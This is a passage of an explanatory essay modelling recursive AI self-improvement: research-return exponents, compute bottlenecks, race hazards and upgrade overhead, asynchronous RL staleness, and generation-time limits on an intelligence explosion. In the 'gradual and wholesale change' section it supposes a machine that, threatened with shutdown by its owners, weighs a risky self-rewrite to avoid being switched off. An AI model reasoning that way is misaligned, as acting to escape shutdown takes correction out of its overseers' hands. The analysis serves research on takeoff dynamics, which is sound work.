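For AI, A is the efficiency of the software, or how much research a given computer can do. L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures "fishing out", the tendency of the remaining ideas to get harder to find.

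With a fixed number of human researchers and any positive β, the percentage growth of A falls over time. AI researchers change this, because better software lets the same computers do more research. If C is the compute that runs them, then L = C·A. Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same move decades ago in models of AI that speeds up progress in hardware. Substituting for L gives

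dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C held fixed, this is the basic equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth explodes only if λ is greater than β.

When λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much research as the one before, but the machine does that research twice as fast. If β is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. An explosion can therefore happen even if ideas get harder to find, as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last. Benthall's example of linear growth corresponds to β = 2, where each doubling takes four times as much research as the last.

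Here is one case on each side of the line. In both, A starts at 1 and grows at 10 per cent a month.

| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 (r = 1.3) | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.3 months | 7.7 months |
| Second doubling | 5.1 months | 9.5 months |
| Third doubling | 4.1 months | 11.7 months |
| Efficiency after 12 months | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Efficiency after 24 months | 70 | 6.1 |
| Outcome | infinite in month 33 | slows for ever, with no ceiling |

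The improvement share is part of C, so doubling the share now multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^λ.

Ord regards this efficiency-only model as something like a lower bound, since an AI could also do research that makes it cleverer.

### What past research suggests about the balance

If research labour and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of labour equals λ/β. For example, if the number of researchers grows by 20 per cent a year and efficiency by 30 per cent, λ/β is about 1.5. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that past data can therefore suggest whether automated research would lead to an explosion, even though the data come from research done by people.

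This refines one of Newman's proposed warning signs. He wrote that if AI progress continued only because research spending kept growing exponentially, that would be evidence against a takeoff. In Jones's model, research with a fixed β above zero always needs growing inputs to sustain exponential progress, whether or not automation would make progress explode. Growing inputs are therefore evidence against an explosion only if they grow faster than the software improves.

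Eth and Davidson collected estimates of this ratio, which they call r and define as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. This r is not the returns exponent, although both have their threshold at one.

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 1.6 |
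| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Boolean satisfiability (testing whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general, on large problems | about 4 |

Epoch AI made all of these estimates except the last. For image recognition, it measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers involving both computer vision and deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. The range, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, already allows for a slowdown. Eth and Davidson warn that the true uncertainty is wider, because the average author may have become more or less productive over the period.

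The other rows are less relevant to modern AI. The chess, logic and planning programs mostly don't use deep learning, and the reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data rather than computation. The last row divides a typical 28 per cent annual gain in algorithms by a growth rate of about 7 per cent, which Eth and Davidson took from American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They advise taking it with "an especially large grain of salt".

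From these figures, their best guess for AI software as a whole is about 1 to 4. This includes two upward adjustments, each by up to a factor of two, once for techniques that improve a model after training and once for new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they rest on much rougher evidence than the image-recognition estimate. Without the adjustments, that estimate could be above or below one.

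Suppose software takes a month to double when AI first does all the research, and no effort is wasted on duplicate work. If the ratio is 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If it is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the level of software in the model becomes infinite within three months. They call the first case a fizzle, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think this is roughly as fast as the most powerful AI systems improve today with the help of more and better hardware.

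Growth could also stay close to exponential even if λ and β were not equal. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might put up barriers when progress seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the Covid pandemic. These reactions would keep returning the growth rate to an equilibrium.

When the ratio is above one, how soon an explosion would come still depends on the sizes of λ and β. The ratio is 2 both when λ = 1 and β = 0.5 and when λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, but r is 1.5 in the first case and only 1.2 in the second. If growth starts at 10 per cent a month, the first case reaches infinity in 20 months and the second in 50. A low λ also weakens the initial boost from automation, since a thousand times as much labour speeds up research only 16-fold if λ is 0.4. Eth and Davidson expect AIs to duplicate less work than people do,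 because they can share databases and copy themselves.

Several papers reach similar conclusions, but they draw on overlapping evidence. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, acknowledge that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates, so the agreement between the two papers adds little evidence. A later survey, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), calls the evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed", although it too concludes that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

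Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the model to several kinds of research that help one another, and add the loop in which higher output funds more research. An explosion then no longer requires λ to exceed β in software alone, because gains elsewhere can make up the difference. In their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating software research fully and the other sectors by 5 per cent produces a singularity within six years. They describe the simulation as simple, and the result depends on the assumed strength of each loop. Cunningham and colleagues still list estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic loops as future work.

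They also list measuring returns to research away from the "balanced growth path", on which inputs and technology grow at steady rates. That gap affects every estimate in the table, because the data come from decades in which the number of researchers rose gradually, whereas full automation might multiply research labour a hundredfold in a short time. Nobody has observed what such a jump does to λ or β. Ord adds that, unless we know the form of the equation in advance, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth. Returns could hold up over the measured range and fall beyond it, or do the reverse.

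### No other input holds the research back

Automated researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. Newman expects that a large number of them would have far more ideas than they could test. He also expects training data to run short, since text written by people may not be enough to train a model beyond human ability.

Whether a fixed supply of computers would stop an explosion depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as an elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs uses σ per cent more research compute per worker. When σ is above one, labour and compute are good substitutes, so thinking can replace many experiments. When σ is below one, they are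 complements, and more of one is of little use without more of the other.

The table shows how much this matters if automation makes research labour a thousand times as plentiful while compute for experiments stays the same. It weights both inputs equally and uses the exponents from the explosive case above, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5.

| σ | Increase in effective research effort | Long-run r |
|---|---|---|
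| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.5 |
| 1 | 32 times | 0.9 |
| 2.58 | 330 times | 1.3 |

Only the last row still explodes. When σ is 0.5, effective effort can at most double, however many AI researchers there are. In general, when σ is below one and compute is fixed, an explosion requires a negative β, which means each discovery makes the next proportional gain easier. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then set off an explosion.

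They estimated σ from the choices of four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. That gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

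Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments close to the scale of the largest current models. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but a full-size experiment needs a hundred times as much of it, the experiment becomes ten times as expensive. In the data, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, but the companies didn't replace experiments with staff. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

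The data can't show which version is right, partly because the companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated each company's training compute and assumed that research compute was always a third of it, a ratio based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ, but if the ratio changed over the years, both could be wrong. The second estimate is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

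Both versions have other weaknesses. The staff counts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Cheaper compute, higher pay and larger models also arrived together, so 27 observations can't easily separate their effects. The first version has the better data, but allowing for the size of the largest models completely changed its result, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct.

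Another problem is that compute per researcher rose enormously between 2014 and 2024, whereas in a software-only explosion it would fall, because AI labour would multiply while the computers stayed the same. Both versions assume that σ is the same in the two situations, and the data do not test this.

In response to the bottleneck, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computation as before, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because the largest models improve at the same time. When algorithms become twice as efficient, both a full-size training run and the research budget double in effective size, so the company can run only as many full-size experiments as before.

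The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers have to experiment at full size. If they can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. That alone doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the supply of computation is still fixed. But if more capable AIs became steadily better at predicting large results from small tests, the effective number of experiments would rise with capability, even without more computers. Newman has doubts about an explosion, but he allows that superintelligent researchers might do this.

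## Race hazards and the overhead of changing a running system

So far, the machine with a thousand computers has installed each upgrade by stopping for a known number of days and restarting at a higher speed. A system that changes itself while it is running can also corrupt work in progress, and guarding against this takes computation from both the queue and the self-improvement module.

The typical fault is a race hazard, which arises when two processes use or change the same thing and the result depends on which acts first. The term does not refer to competition between AI developers.

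### Two race hazards, step by step

A task can start under one version of a component and finish under another. Suppose the machine translates letters, and a naming component replaces people's names with numbers so that the translator doesn't alter them. After the translation, the naming component looks up the numbers and puts the names back. The old version assigns numbers in order of appearance, and a new version assigns them in alphabetical order of the names.

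1. The old version reads a letter in which Zhou appears before Adams. It replaces Zhou with 1 and Adams with 2.
2. While the translator works on the letter, the module installs the new version.
3. The new version numbers the names alphabetically, so Adams is 1 and Zhou is 2.
4. It puts the names back, and the two people have changed places throughout the letter.

Each version works correctly on its own, so testing them separately would reveal nothing.

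The other hazard requires two improvers, which are programs within the module that look for upgrades. Suppose a setting makes every computer run eight small programs at once. One improver finds a way to free enough memory for two more programs, and the other finds a separate way to make room for three.

1. The first improver reads the setting, which is 8.
2. The second improver also reads 8.
3. The first adds 2 and writes 10.
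4. The second adds 3 to the 8 it read earlier and writes 11.

The setting should be 13, but the first improver's change is lost. Improvers can also conflict without changing the same setting. If 10 gigabytes of memory are free, two improvers may each check this and then each install a component that needs 6, for a total of 12.

St. Olaf College's *Solutions to the Dining Philosopher problem*, a page for computer science students, explains that race hazards are hard to fix because they depend on exact timing, and a programmer can't expect to repeat the timing that caused a failure. Testing helps less than usual for the same reason. If a fault appears in one installation in a thousand, a hundred trial installations will miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

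### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to stop all work during the change. Each of the machine's thousand computers takes a day to finish a job. If the machine abandons the jobs in progress, it loses half a day's work per computer on average, or 500 jobs. If it lets every computer finish its present job and then wait for the others, the average wait is also half a day, so the loss is the same. But if one job has four days left to run, the other computers wait about three and a half days on average, and the loss from waiting rises to about 3,500 jobs.

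Stopping and restarting a program can interrupt service and lose data (Pina, 2016), and a full restart of a large system may take a long time (*Change Is the Only Constant*, 2022). Users and administrators often delay updates to the kernel, the core of an operating system, because each one requires a reboot (Siniavine, *Seamless Kernel Updates*, 2012). The delay leaves their computers open to attack for longer.

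A remedy with less overhead is to lock only the parts that the change affects, but it is hard to know when a part is safe to change. The naming component is idle while the translator works, yet changing it during that time swaps the names. *The evolving philosophers problem* (Kramer and Magee, 1990) gave a stricter condition than idleness, called quiescence. A component is quiescent if it is idle, will start nothing new, and is not needed for any unfinished task. To meet this condition, the machine has to hold back new letters until it has finished the half-translated ones.

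Quiescence keeps the system consistent, but it can block a lot of work. If every job passes through the naming component, locking that component eventually stops the whole machine. The computer scientist Michel Wermelinger built on this framework and tried to reduce how much of the system has to freeze and for how long. He proposed freezing the connections between components instead of the components, and making several changes in parallel where possible. Some later conditions block less work than quiescence, but the weaker ones can fail when a single task spans several computers.

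Locks would also prevent the setting from being lost. The first improver would lock it before reading and release it after writing, so the second would read 10 and write 13. But locks can cause a deadlock. If one improver locks the translator and waits for the dictionary, while another locks the dictionary and waits for the translator, neither can continue. *The Case for DBMS Live Patching [Extended Version]* (2024) deals with a similar problem in databases that run many threads (strands of a program that run side by side). Its method pauses the threads in an order that depends on their roles, and its tests ran without deadlocks. Rommel, Dietrich and colleagues, in *From Global to Local Quiescence*, avoid halting all threads at once by letting each thread move to the new code when it reaches a safe point.

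Another remedy is to change a copy and then switch over to it. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, points out that a program may crash if it alters the code it is running, and so expects an AI to rewrite a copy instead. Pina notes that systems which can't stop update some machines while the others keep working, using spare hardware already there in case of breakdowns. Our machine has no spare computers, so running a full-sized copy would take 500 computers away from the queue. It could instead upgrade 100 computers at a time. If installation takes half a day per computer, the total loss is still 500 jobs, but work never stops completely.

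During such an upgrade, the machine runs two versions at once and has to keep each letter with the version that started it. Keeping several versions is itself a remedy, because each job uses only one version and no computer has to wait for the others. But it requires memory for every version, and it leaves some computers with less and less to do as the old version's jobs run out. Keeping several versions also doesn't stop two improvers from overwriting each other's changes.

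### Waiting for new weights or working with old ones

AI developers face the same choice when they train language models by reinforcement learning. Workers, which are copies of the model, write answers to problems. A checker scores the answers, and a trainer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The workers then need the new weights. In synchronous training, the trainer waits for every answer in a batch, so one long answer can leave most of the chips idle. In asynchronous training, the workers keep writing while the trainer updates the model. This keeps the chips busy, but the trainer uses answers from older versions of the model. An answer's staleness is the number of versions it lags behind the current model.

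Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff at ByteDance on competition mathematics in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*. In one task the model answered directly, and in the other it could run programs while working. The table gives the best average accuracy on six tests within 300 training steps. The last row is their own method, PACE, which works asynchronously but discards some stale answers.

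| Method | Seconds per training step | Accuracy, direct answers | Accuracy, with programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 97.0 | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous | 26.2 | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| PACE | 28.2 | 41.3% | 47.9% |

Waiting made each step 3.7 times as long, but training without waiting lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the first task and 16 on the second. The comparison is somewhat unfair to plain asynchronous training, which reaches 300 steps in about a quarter of the time and might improve further if it ran as long as synchronous training.

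PACE distinguishes staleness that builds up while a worker writes an answer from staleness that builds up while the finished answer waits for the trainer. Suppose a worker writes half an answer with version 10 of the weights and half with version 12, and the trainer uses it at version 15. The average staleness is 4, of which 1 comes from writing and 3 from waiting. The waiting has no benefit, because extra answers don't speed up a trainer that is already busy. PACE therefore discards answers when the number waiting exceeds a target. With 125 answers waiting and a target of 100, it aims to discard a fifth.

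Discarding the oldest answers would remove too many long ones, which tend to belong to harder problems. PACE therefore gives less weight to the age an answer gains while it is being written if the start of the answer is still about as likely under the current model. When Li and colleagues counted age from both writing and waiting in full, accuracy on direct answers fell to 39.2 per cent. When they ignored waiting time when choosing which answers to discard, it fell to 36.2 per cent, no better than plain asynchronous training.

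PACE matched synchronous training's accuracy on direct answers with 47 per cent less computing time, which makes it 1.9 times as fast. Each of its steps was 3.4 times as fast, so it probably needed nearly twice as many steps. A self-improving system that measured only its updates per hour would therefore overestimate its progress.

Stale weights don't always do measurable harm. *RL in the Wild* (2025) found that asynchronous training raised throughput by about 60 per cent without lowering performance on later tests. One possible reason for the difference is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. An answer generated by weights eight versions old does less harm if the weights have barely changed since.

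Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, tested this with a common training method and no correction for staleness. They varied the learning rate and the number of updates between deliveries of new weights to the workers. Training collapsed when the product of the two exceeded a roughly constant limit. The highest stable learning rate they tried was 2 × 10⁻⁷ with deliveries every 8 updates, and half that with deliveries every 16. Some unstable runs improved for a while before they collapsed, so early progress was not a reliable sign of stability. At 32 updates between deliveries, a model trained at a rate of 10⁻⁷ collapsed after 320 updates, while one trained at 8 × 10⁻⁸ was still stable after about 1,400. The models had 1 and 3 billion weights, and the limit may differ for larger ones.

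New weights often arrive while a worker is partway through an answer. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts two ways of handling this. One system, AReaL, interrupts the answer, recalculates the worker's stored intermediate results with the new weights, and continues. The answer then comes from more than one version of the weights, but AReaL's training method allows for the mixture. A newer system lets each worker finish its current small batch before taking new weights, which avoids both the recalculation and the mixture.

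Keeping several versions of the weights in use at once also works. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Meituan in which some workers finish long answers with old weights while others start new answers with the latest ones. On 64 chips, the trainer sat waiting for answers 65 per cent of the time under synchronous training and 12 per cent under DORA. On 128 chips the figures were 73 and 24 per cent, and DORA's throughput was 2.12 times that of synchronous training. Moving work and weights took about 4 per cent of the running time at both sizes. The model learned somewhat more slowly, though, when answers could be three versions old instead of one.

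Staleness also depends on how fast the trainer is relative to the workers. *Laminar* (2025) sets no limit on staleness, so a finished answer's staleness is the number of versions the trainer produced while a worker was writing it, typically fewer than three. If the trainer became ten times faster and answers still took the same time to write, that number would rise tenfold.

### Testing, undoing and coordinating

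Improvements also need testing, and smaller ones need more. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1 per cent improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games. The improved program might win 5,050 of them and lose 4,950. Even that is weak evidence because, if we ignore draws, two equal programs would produce a result at least as good for the new one about 16 per cent of the time. Scientists often require an effect twice as large as its standard error, which would take 40,000 games. Halving the improvement quadruples the number of games, so a machine that has used up its large improvements needs far more testing for the small ones that remain. But if test cases can come from the queue, most of this testing also produces useful work.

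Turchin calls testing the most time-consuming part of self-improvement and expects the burden to grow, because the number of possible internal states rises exponentially with the number of variables. A more complex AI would then have to either test exponentially more or accumulate faults. This is probably too pessimistic, because engineers don't test every combination of states in a large program. They divide it into parts that affect one another in limited ways and mostly test each part on its own. But race hazards are faults in how the parts interact, so they are the faults this testing is most likely to miss.

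Some faulty upgrades get through and have to be undone. Suppose an upgrade has a 10 per cent chance of a fault that spoils every job for three days before anyone notices. Redoing the jobs and restoring the old version would take as much computation as 3,500 jobs, so the expected loss is 350 jobs. A one-day test on 100 computers displaces 100 jobs, and delaying an upgrade that would raise output by 10 per cent loses about 100 more. The test is worth running if it catches more than about half of such faults. Undoing an upgrade takes more work if other upgrades already depend on it, since they may have to be undone too. The machine also needs to keep the old version where the new one can't damage it.

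More improvers find more upgrades, but they also need coordination. Amdahl's law, which limits partly automated research, applies here too. If a fraction p of the work has to happen one step at a time, extra workers can't speed up the whole job by more than a factor of 1/p. Suppose only one improver can install an upgrade at a time and installation is 5 per cent of the work. Ten improvers then work 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred work 16.8 times as fast, and no number of improvers can reach 20 times.

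Improvers may also have to keep up with one another's changes. If each improver spends 0.5 per cent of its time following every other one, 100 improvers achieve as much as 50 working alone, and 200 achieve as much as one. Splitting them into teams that work on separate parts would avoid most of this overhead.

The machine can also change during a test. Suppose ten improvers each test an upgrade for five days before installing it, and each installs one every 20 days on average. During one test, the other nine install an average of 2.25 upgrades. If they install at random times, the machine will change during nearly nine tests in ten. Many of the changes won't affect the upgrade being tested, but the improver has to check. A lock would prevent the changes but would make the other improvers wait.

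### How often to upgrade

If every installation has a fixed overhead, the module can reduce the total overhead by collecting improvements and installing them together. Let F be the overhead of one installation in days of capacity, so F = 2 is equivalent to 2,000 jobs on the original machine. Let g be the rate at which new improvements become available, as a fraction of capability per day. Every T days, the machine installs all the improvements it has collected.

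The installations take up a fraction F/T of the machine's time. Just after one, the machine is up to date, and just before the next it is behind by gT, so on average it is behind by gT/2. The total loss, compared with a machine that installs every improvement at once and at no cost, is

F/T + gT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The slope of the total is −F/T² + g/2, which is zero at

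T = √(2F/g)

At that interval each term equals √(Fg/2), so the minimum loss is √(2Fg). Shopkeepers can use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock when every delivery has a fixed charge.

With F = 2 and g = 1 per cent a day, the machine should upgrade every 20 days and will lose 20 per cent of its potential output. If improvements arrive four times as fast, it should upgrade every 10 days and will lose 40 per cent. The exact interval isn't critical. In the first case, upgrading every 30 days would raise the loss only to about 22 per cent.

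The approximation works when both F/T and gT are small. It treats the two losses as separate, although a stopped machine can't also lose output by running old software. It also ignores compounding. If improvements compound and the loss covers the whole cycle, the true minimum loss is about 19 per cent in the first case and 35 per cent in the second. At g = 25 per cent a day, the formula gives a loss of 100 per cent, while the true minimum is about 70 per cent.

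Two of the formula's other assumptions matter more. First, it assumes F stays the same however many improvements the machine installs together, but a large bundle may take longer to test and has more chances for a clash. Second, it counts only lost output. If the waiting improvements would have helped the module find the next ones, delay also slows later progress, and the machine should upgrade more often.

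### When overhead stops growth

Overhead alone doesn't stop growth, so it doesn't produce an equilibrium. If improvements come from outside at a steady rate, the machine stays a fixed percentage behind what is available and grows at the same rate. If the machine's own module finds them and has to stop during installations, spending a tenth of the time on installation slows growth by about a tenth.

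Whether overhead can stop growth depends on how F, the number of days an upgrade stops the machine, changes as the machine becomes more capable. Suppose every upgrade adds 10 per cent, and the owners discount later work by 5 per cent a month. An upgrade is then worth making if F is less than about 57. The table starts with F = 2 and shows four ways it could change.

| When capability doubles, F | F at 10 times the original capability | F at 100 times | Result |
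|---|---|---|---|
| halves | 0.2 days | 0.02 days | overhead fades away |
| stays the same | 2 days | 2 days | upgrades remain worthwhile |
| rises by 41% | 6.3 days | 20 days | stops at about 820 times |
| doubles | 20 days | 200 days | stops at about 29 times |

If an upgrade requires a fixed amount of computation, such as a standard set of tests, F halves when the machine's capability doubles. If the delay is a fixed length of time, such as a review by people, F stays the same. A fixed delay never makes an upgrade unprofitable here, but it limits how many upgrades the machine can make in a year and so how fast it can grow. If testing and coordination become harder faster than the machine becomes better at them, F rises, and only in this case the machine reaches a level at which another upgrade isn't worth the interruption. Like the level set by discounting, this one is stable only from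 below.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of chips raised the share of time that synchronous training lost to waiting, but the overhead of coordinating several versions stayed at about 4 per cent. The waiting came from a few long answers, which extra chips couldn't shorten. This suggests that a better design can remove some overhead that would otherwise grow. The tests are weak evidence about how overhead changes as a model becomes more capable, because Hu and colleagues added chips without improving the model.

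Song and colleagues' limit is less encouraging for fast growth than the square-root formula. It requires new weights four times as often when the learning rate is four times as high, whereas under the formula, a machine that improves four times as fast should upgrade only twice as often. If each delivery stops the system for a fixed time, the share of time lost rises in proportion to the learning rate, until no time is left for learning. Learning rate isn't the same as growth in capability, so this is only an analogy, but it shows how the need for stability could restrict a fast-changing system before the loss of output did.

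### Gradual and wholesale change

F also depends on the kind of upgrade. Turchin distinguishes evolution, in which an AI learns, gains hardware and replaces modules, from revolution, in which it changes its architecture, main algorithm or goals. In Turchin's account, revolutions bring most of the gains in capability, but they require the AI to halt and restart or to hand over to a new program. Their results are also hard to predict. Turchin expects an AI to prefer evolution, partly because small changes are less likely to alter its goals or leave it unable to run.

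The arithmetic supports this as long as there are still small improvements to make. Forty upgrades that each take half a day and add 1 per cent to the machine's speed occupy it for 20 days and make it 49 per cent faster. Suppose one large change also takes 20 days and makes it 50 per cent faster, but has a 10 per cent chance of leaving it unable to restart. The small upgrades give almost the same gain without that risk, and the machine starts getting faster after half a day.

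However, small improvements may run out, and Turchin expects each revolution to make more small improvements possible. If only the wholesale change is left, making it raises expected output when more than 77 days of work remain. If the machine keeps a working copy of its old version and can restore it in a day, the threshold falls to 65 days.

Turchin expects an AI under threat to choose revolution more readily, although one with very little time may be unable to prepare it. A machine whose only goal is to finish as many jobs as possible would become more cautious as its time ran short. With 60 days left, the wholesale change would lower its expected output from 60,000 jobs to 54,000, so it should keep working. But if its owners will run it for years provided it becomes 40 per cent faster within those 60 days, and will switch it off if it doesn't, the change gives it a 90 per cent chance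 of doing years of further work that it would certainly lose by continuing unchanged.

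## How long each round of improvement takes, and what stops the climb

Testing and installing an upgrade takes time, so the module can't build on an improvement the moment it finds one. The basic equation, dI/dt = k·s·I^r, leaves out this delay and assumes that every gain in capability speeds up research at once. Ord argues that singular growth depends heavily on this assumption. Improvement really comes in rounds, and he calls the length of a round the generation time, which is the time an AI needs to produce a better version and set it to work on the next.

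Ord's everyday example is a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. The howl seems to rise smoothly, but if the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough, but it may be badly wrong when each step lasts months.

### Growth in rounds

With r = 2, k = 0.5 and a share of 0.2, the machine with a thousand computers became infinitely capable at month 10. Suppose it can install improvements only at the end of each month. The module then works all month with the capability I it had at the start, and adds 0.1·I² by the end.

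| Month | Capability with continuous improvement | Capability with monthly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 10 | infinite | 6.1 |
| 12 | | 20 |
| 15 | | 16,000 |
| 16 | | 26 million |

There is no longer a singularity, because by any date the machine has completed a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount. But growth still outpaces every exponential, because the factor by which capability multiplies each month, 1 + 0.1·I, rises without limit. With rounds of fixed length, any r above one normally produces this kind of growth, whereas the smooth equation needed a rather special formula, such as I·log(I).

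Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach the same conclusion from a smooth equation that contains a delay. In their model, research labour depends on the software that existed a fixed time earlier, so capability stays finite at every date, whatever the returns. With a delay of three months and a λ/β of about 1.39, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, capability would rise from 1,000 times its starting level to a million times its starting level in about 6.4 months. The proof assumes that all the extra research labour arrives after the delay, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements take effect instantly.

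### What singular growth requires

Ord's theorem states exactly when growth in rounds can reach infinity. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and ΔI₁, ΔI₂, ΔI₃ and so on the capability that each one adds. Growth is singular if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

ΔI₁ + ΔI₂ + ΔI₃ + … is infinite.

The condition on time means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, so Ord names it after Zeno, the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps. The condition on gains means that capability eventually passes any given level. Larger gains can't make up for rounds whose length shrinks too slowly.

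Solomonoff's 1985 model meets both conditions. In it, AI does all the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three. The total approaches four years, by which time the computers have doubled in speed infinitely many times. Moravec later showed that the rounds need not shorten so quickly. The total time is still finite if machines in the hundredth round are 10,000 times as fast as those in the first, and machines in the thousandth a million times as fast, but not if they are only 100 and 1,000 times as fast.

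The theorem is a poor guide to how fast a system would grow over any ordinary period. Ord describes a loop whose rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, with each round multiplying capability by 2^C, where C is the capability at the start of the round. The times add up to infinity, so capability is finite at any finite time. Yet if it starts at 1, it has 620 digits after 25 months. In another of his examples, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability then reaches infinity after about 101 years, but it is still only about 70 when half that time has passed.

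### A shortest possible round

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Testing, installing and coordinating upgrades would already set some minimum. Suppose no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five rounds last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would otherwise take about three weeks, but it and every later round take a month.

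| Shortest possible round | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | about 262,000 times |
| none | infinite | |

If each round takes at least some minimum time, growth eventually becomes exponential, so the growth rate reaches an equilibrium while the machine's speed keeps rising. This assumes that every round doubles the speed. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would eventually become linear, and if the rounds multiplied speed by larger and larger factors, the growth rate would never settle.

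Shortening the minimum time per round from three months to one only doubles the machine's speed at year four, but makes the machine 512 times as fast at year five.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a small improvement that speeds up research after a minimum delay. He compares the research productivity it adds with how much harder further progress has become. If the gain is 1.5 times the added difficulty and the delay is six months, the effect of the improvement can multiply by at most 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 in a year. Adding researchers or computers brings the system closer to that limit but can't take it any further.

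### Why early growth can't settle the question

For the first 47 months, Solomonoff's machine improves at the same rate whether or not each doubling of speed must take at least a month. Either way, each doubling halves the time to the next. Even perfect measurements of returns over that period couldn't show whether the machine's speed would become infinite a few weeks later.

Ord shows that this is a general problem. Suppose capability rises at a speed f(I) that depends on its present level. A small step dI then takes dI/f(I), and the time to reach infinity is the sum of all the steps:

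t* = ∫ dI/f(I), from the starting level to infinity

The measured part of the climb adds only a finite time to this total, so whether the total is finite depends entirely on the part nobody has measured. Measured returns above one are still some evidence for an explosion, because a pattern that has held for a while may continue. But Ord would also look at whether the returns are rising or falling, and at how far and how fast the generation time could shrink. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

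A 1960 forecast of world population shows the danger of extrapolating growth to infinity. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a singular curve to two thousand years of population data. According to Li and colleagues, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. But the percentage growth rate of the population peaked within a decade of the forecast and has fallen a long way since.

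Even the easier task of telling acceleration from steady exponential growth can take most of the time before an explosion. Li and colleagues studied an observer who sees every improvement, knows the starting pace and knows exactly how much acceleration to look for. Their example corresponds to r = 1.39, with software initially doubling about every 4.5 months and no minimum length for a round. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs nine of them to keep the chance of error to 5 per cent. By then, the expected wait for the explosion has fallen from 19 months to less than two. If each improvement adds only 10 per cent, the observer needs about 30 of them but can tell sooner, with about a third of the expected time remaining. Real observers would do worse because they don't see every improvement or know the starting pace and acceleration exactly.

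### Which rounds could get shorter

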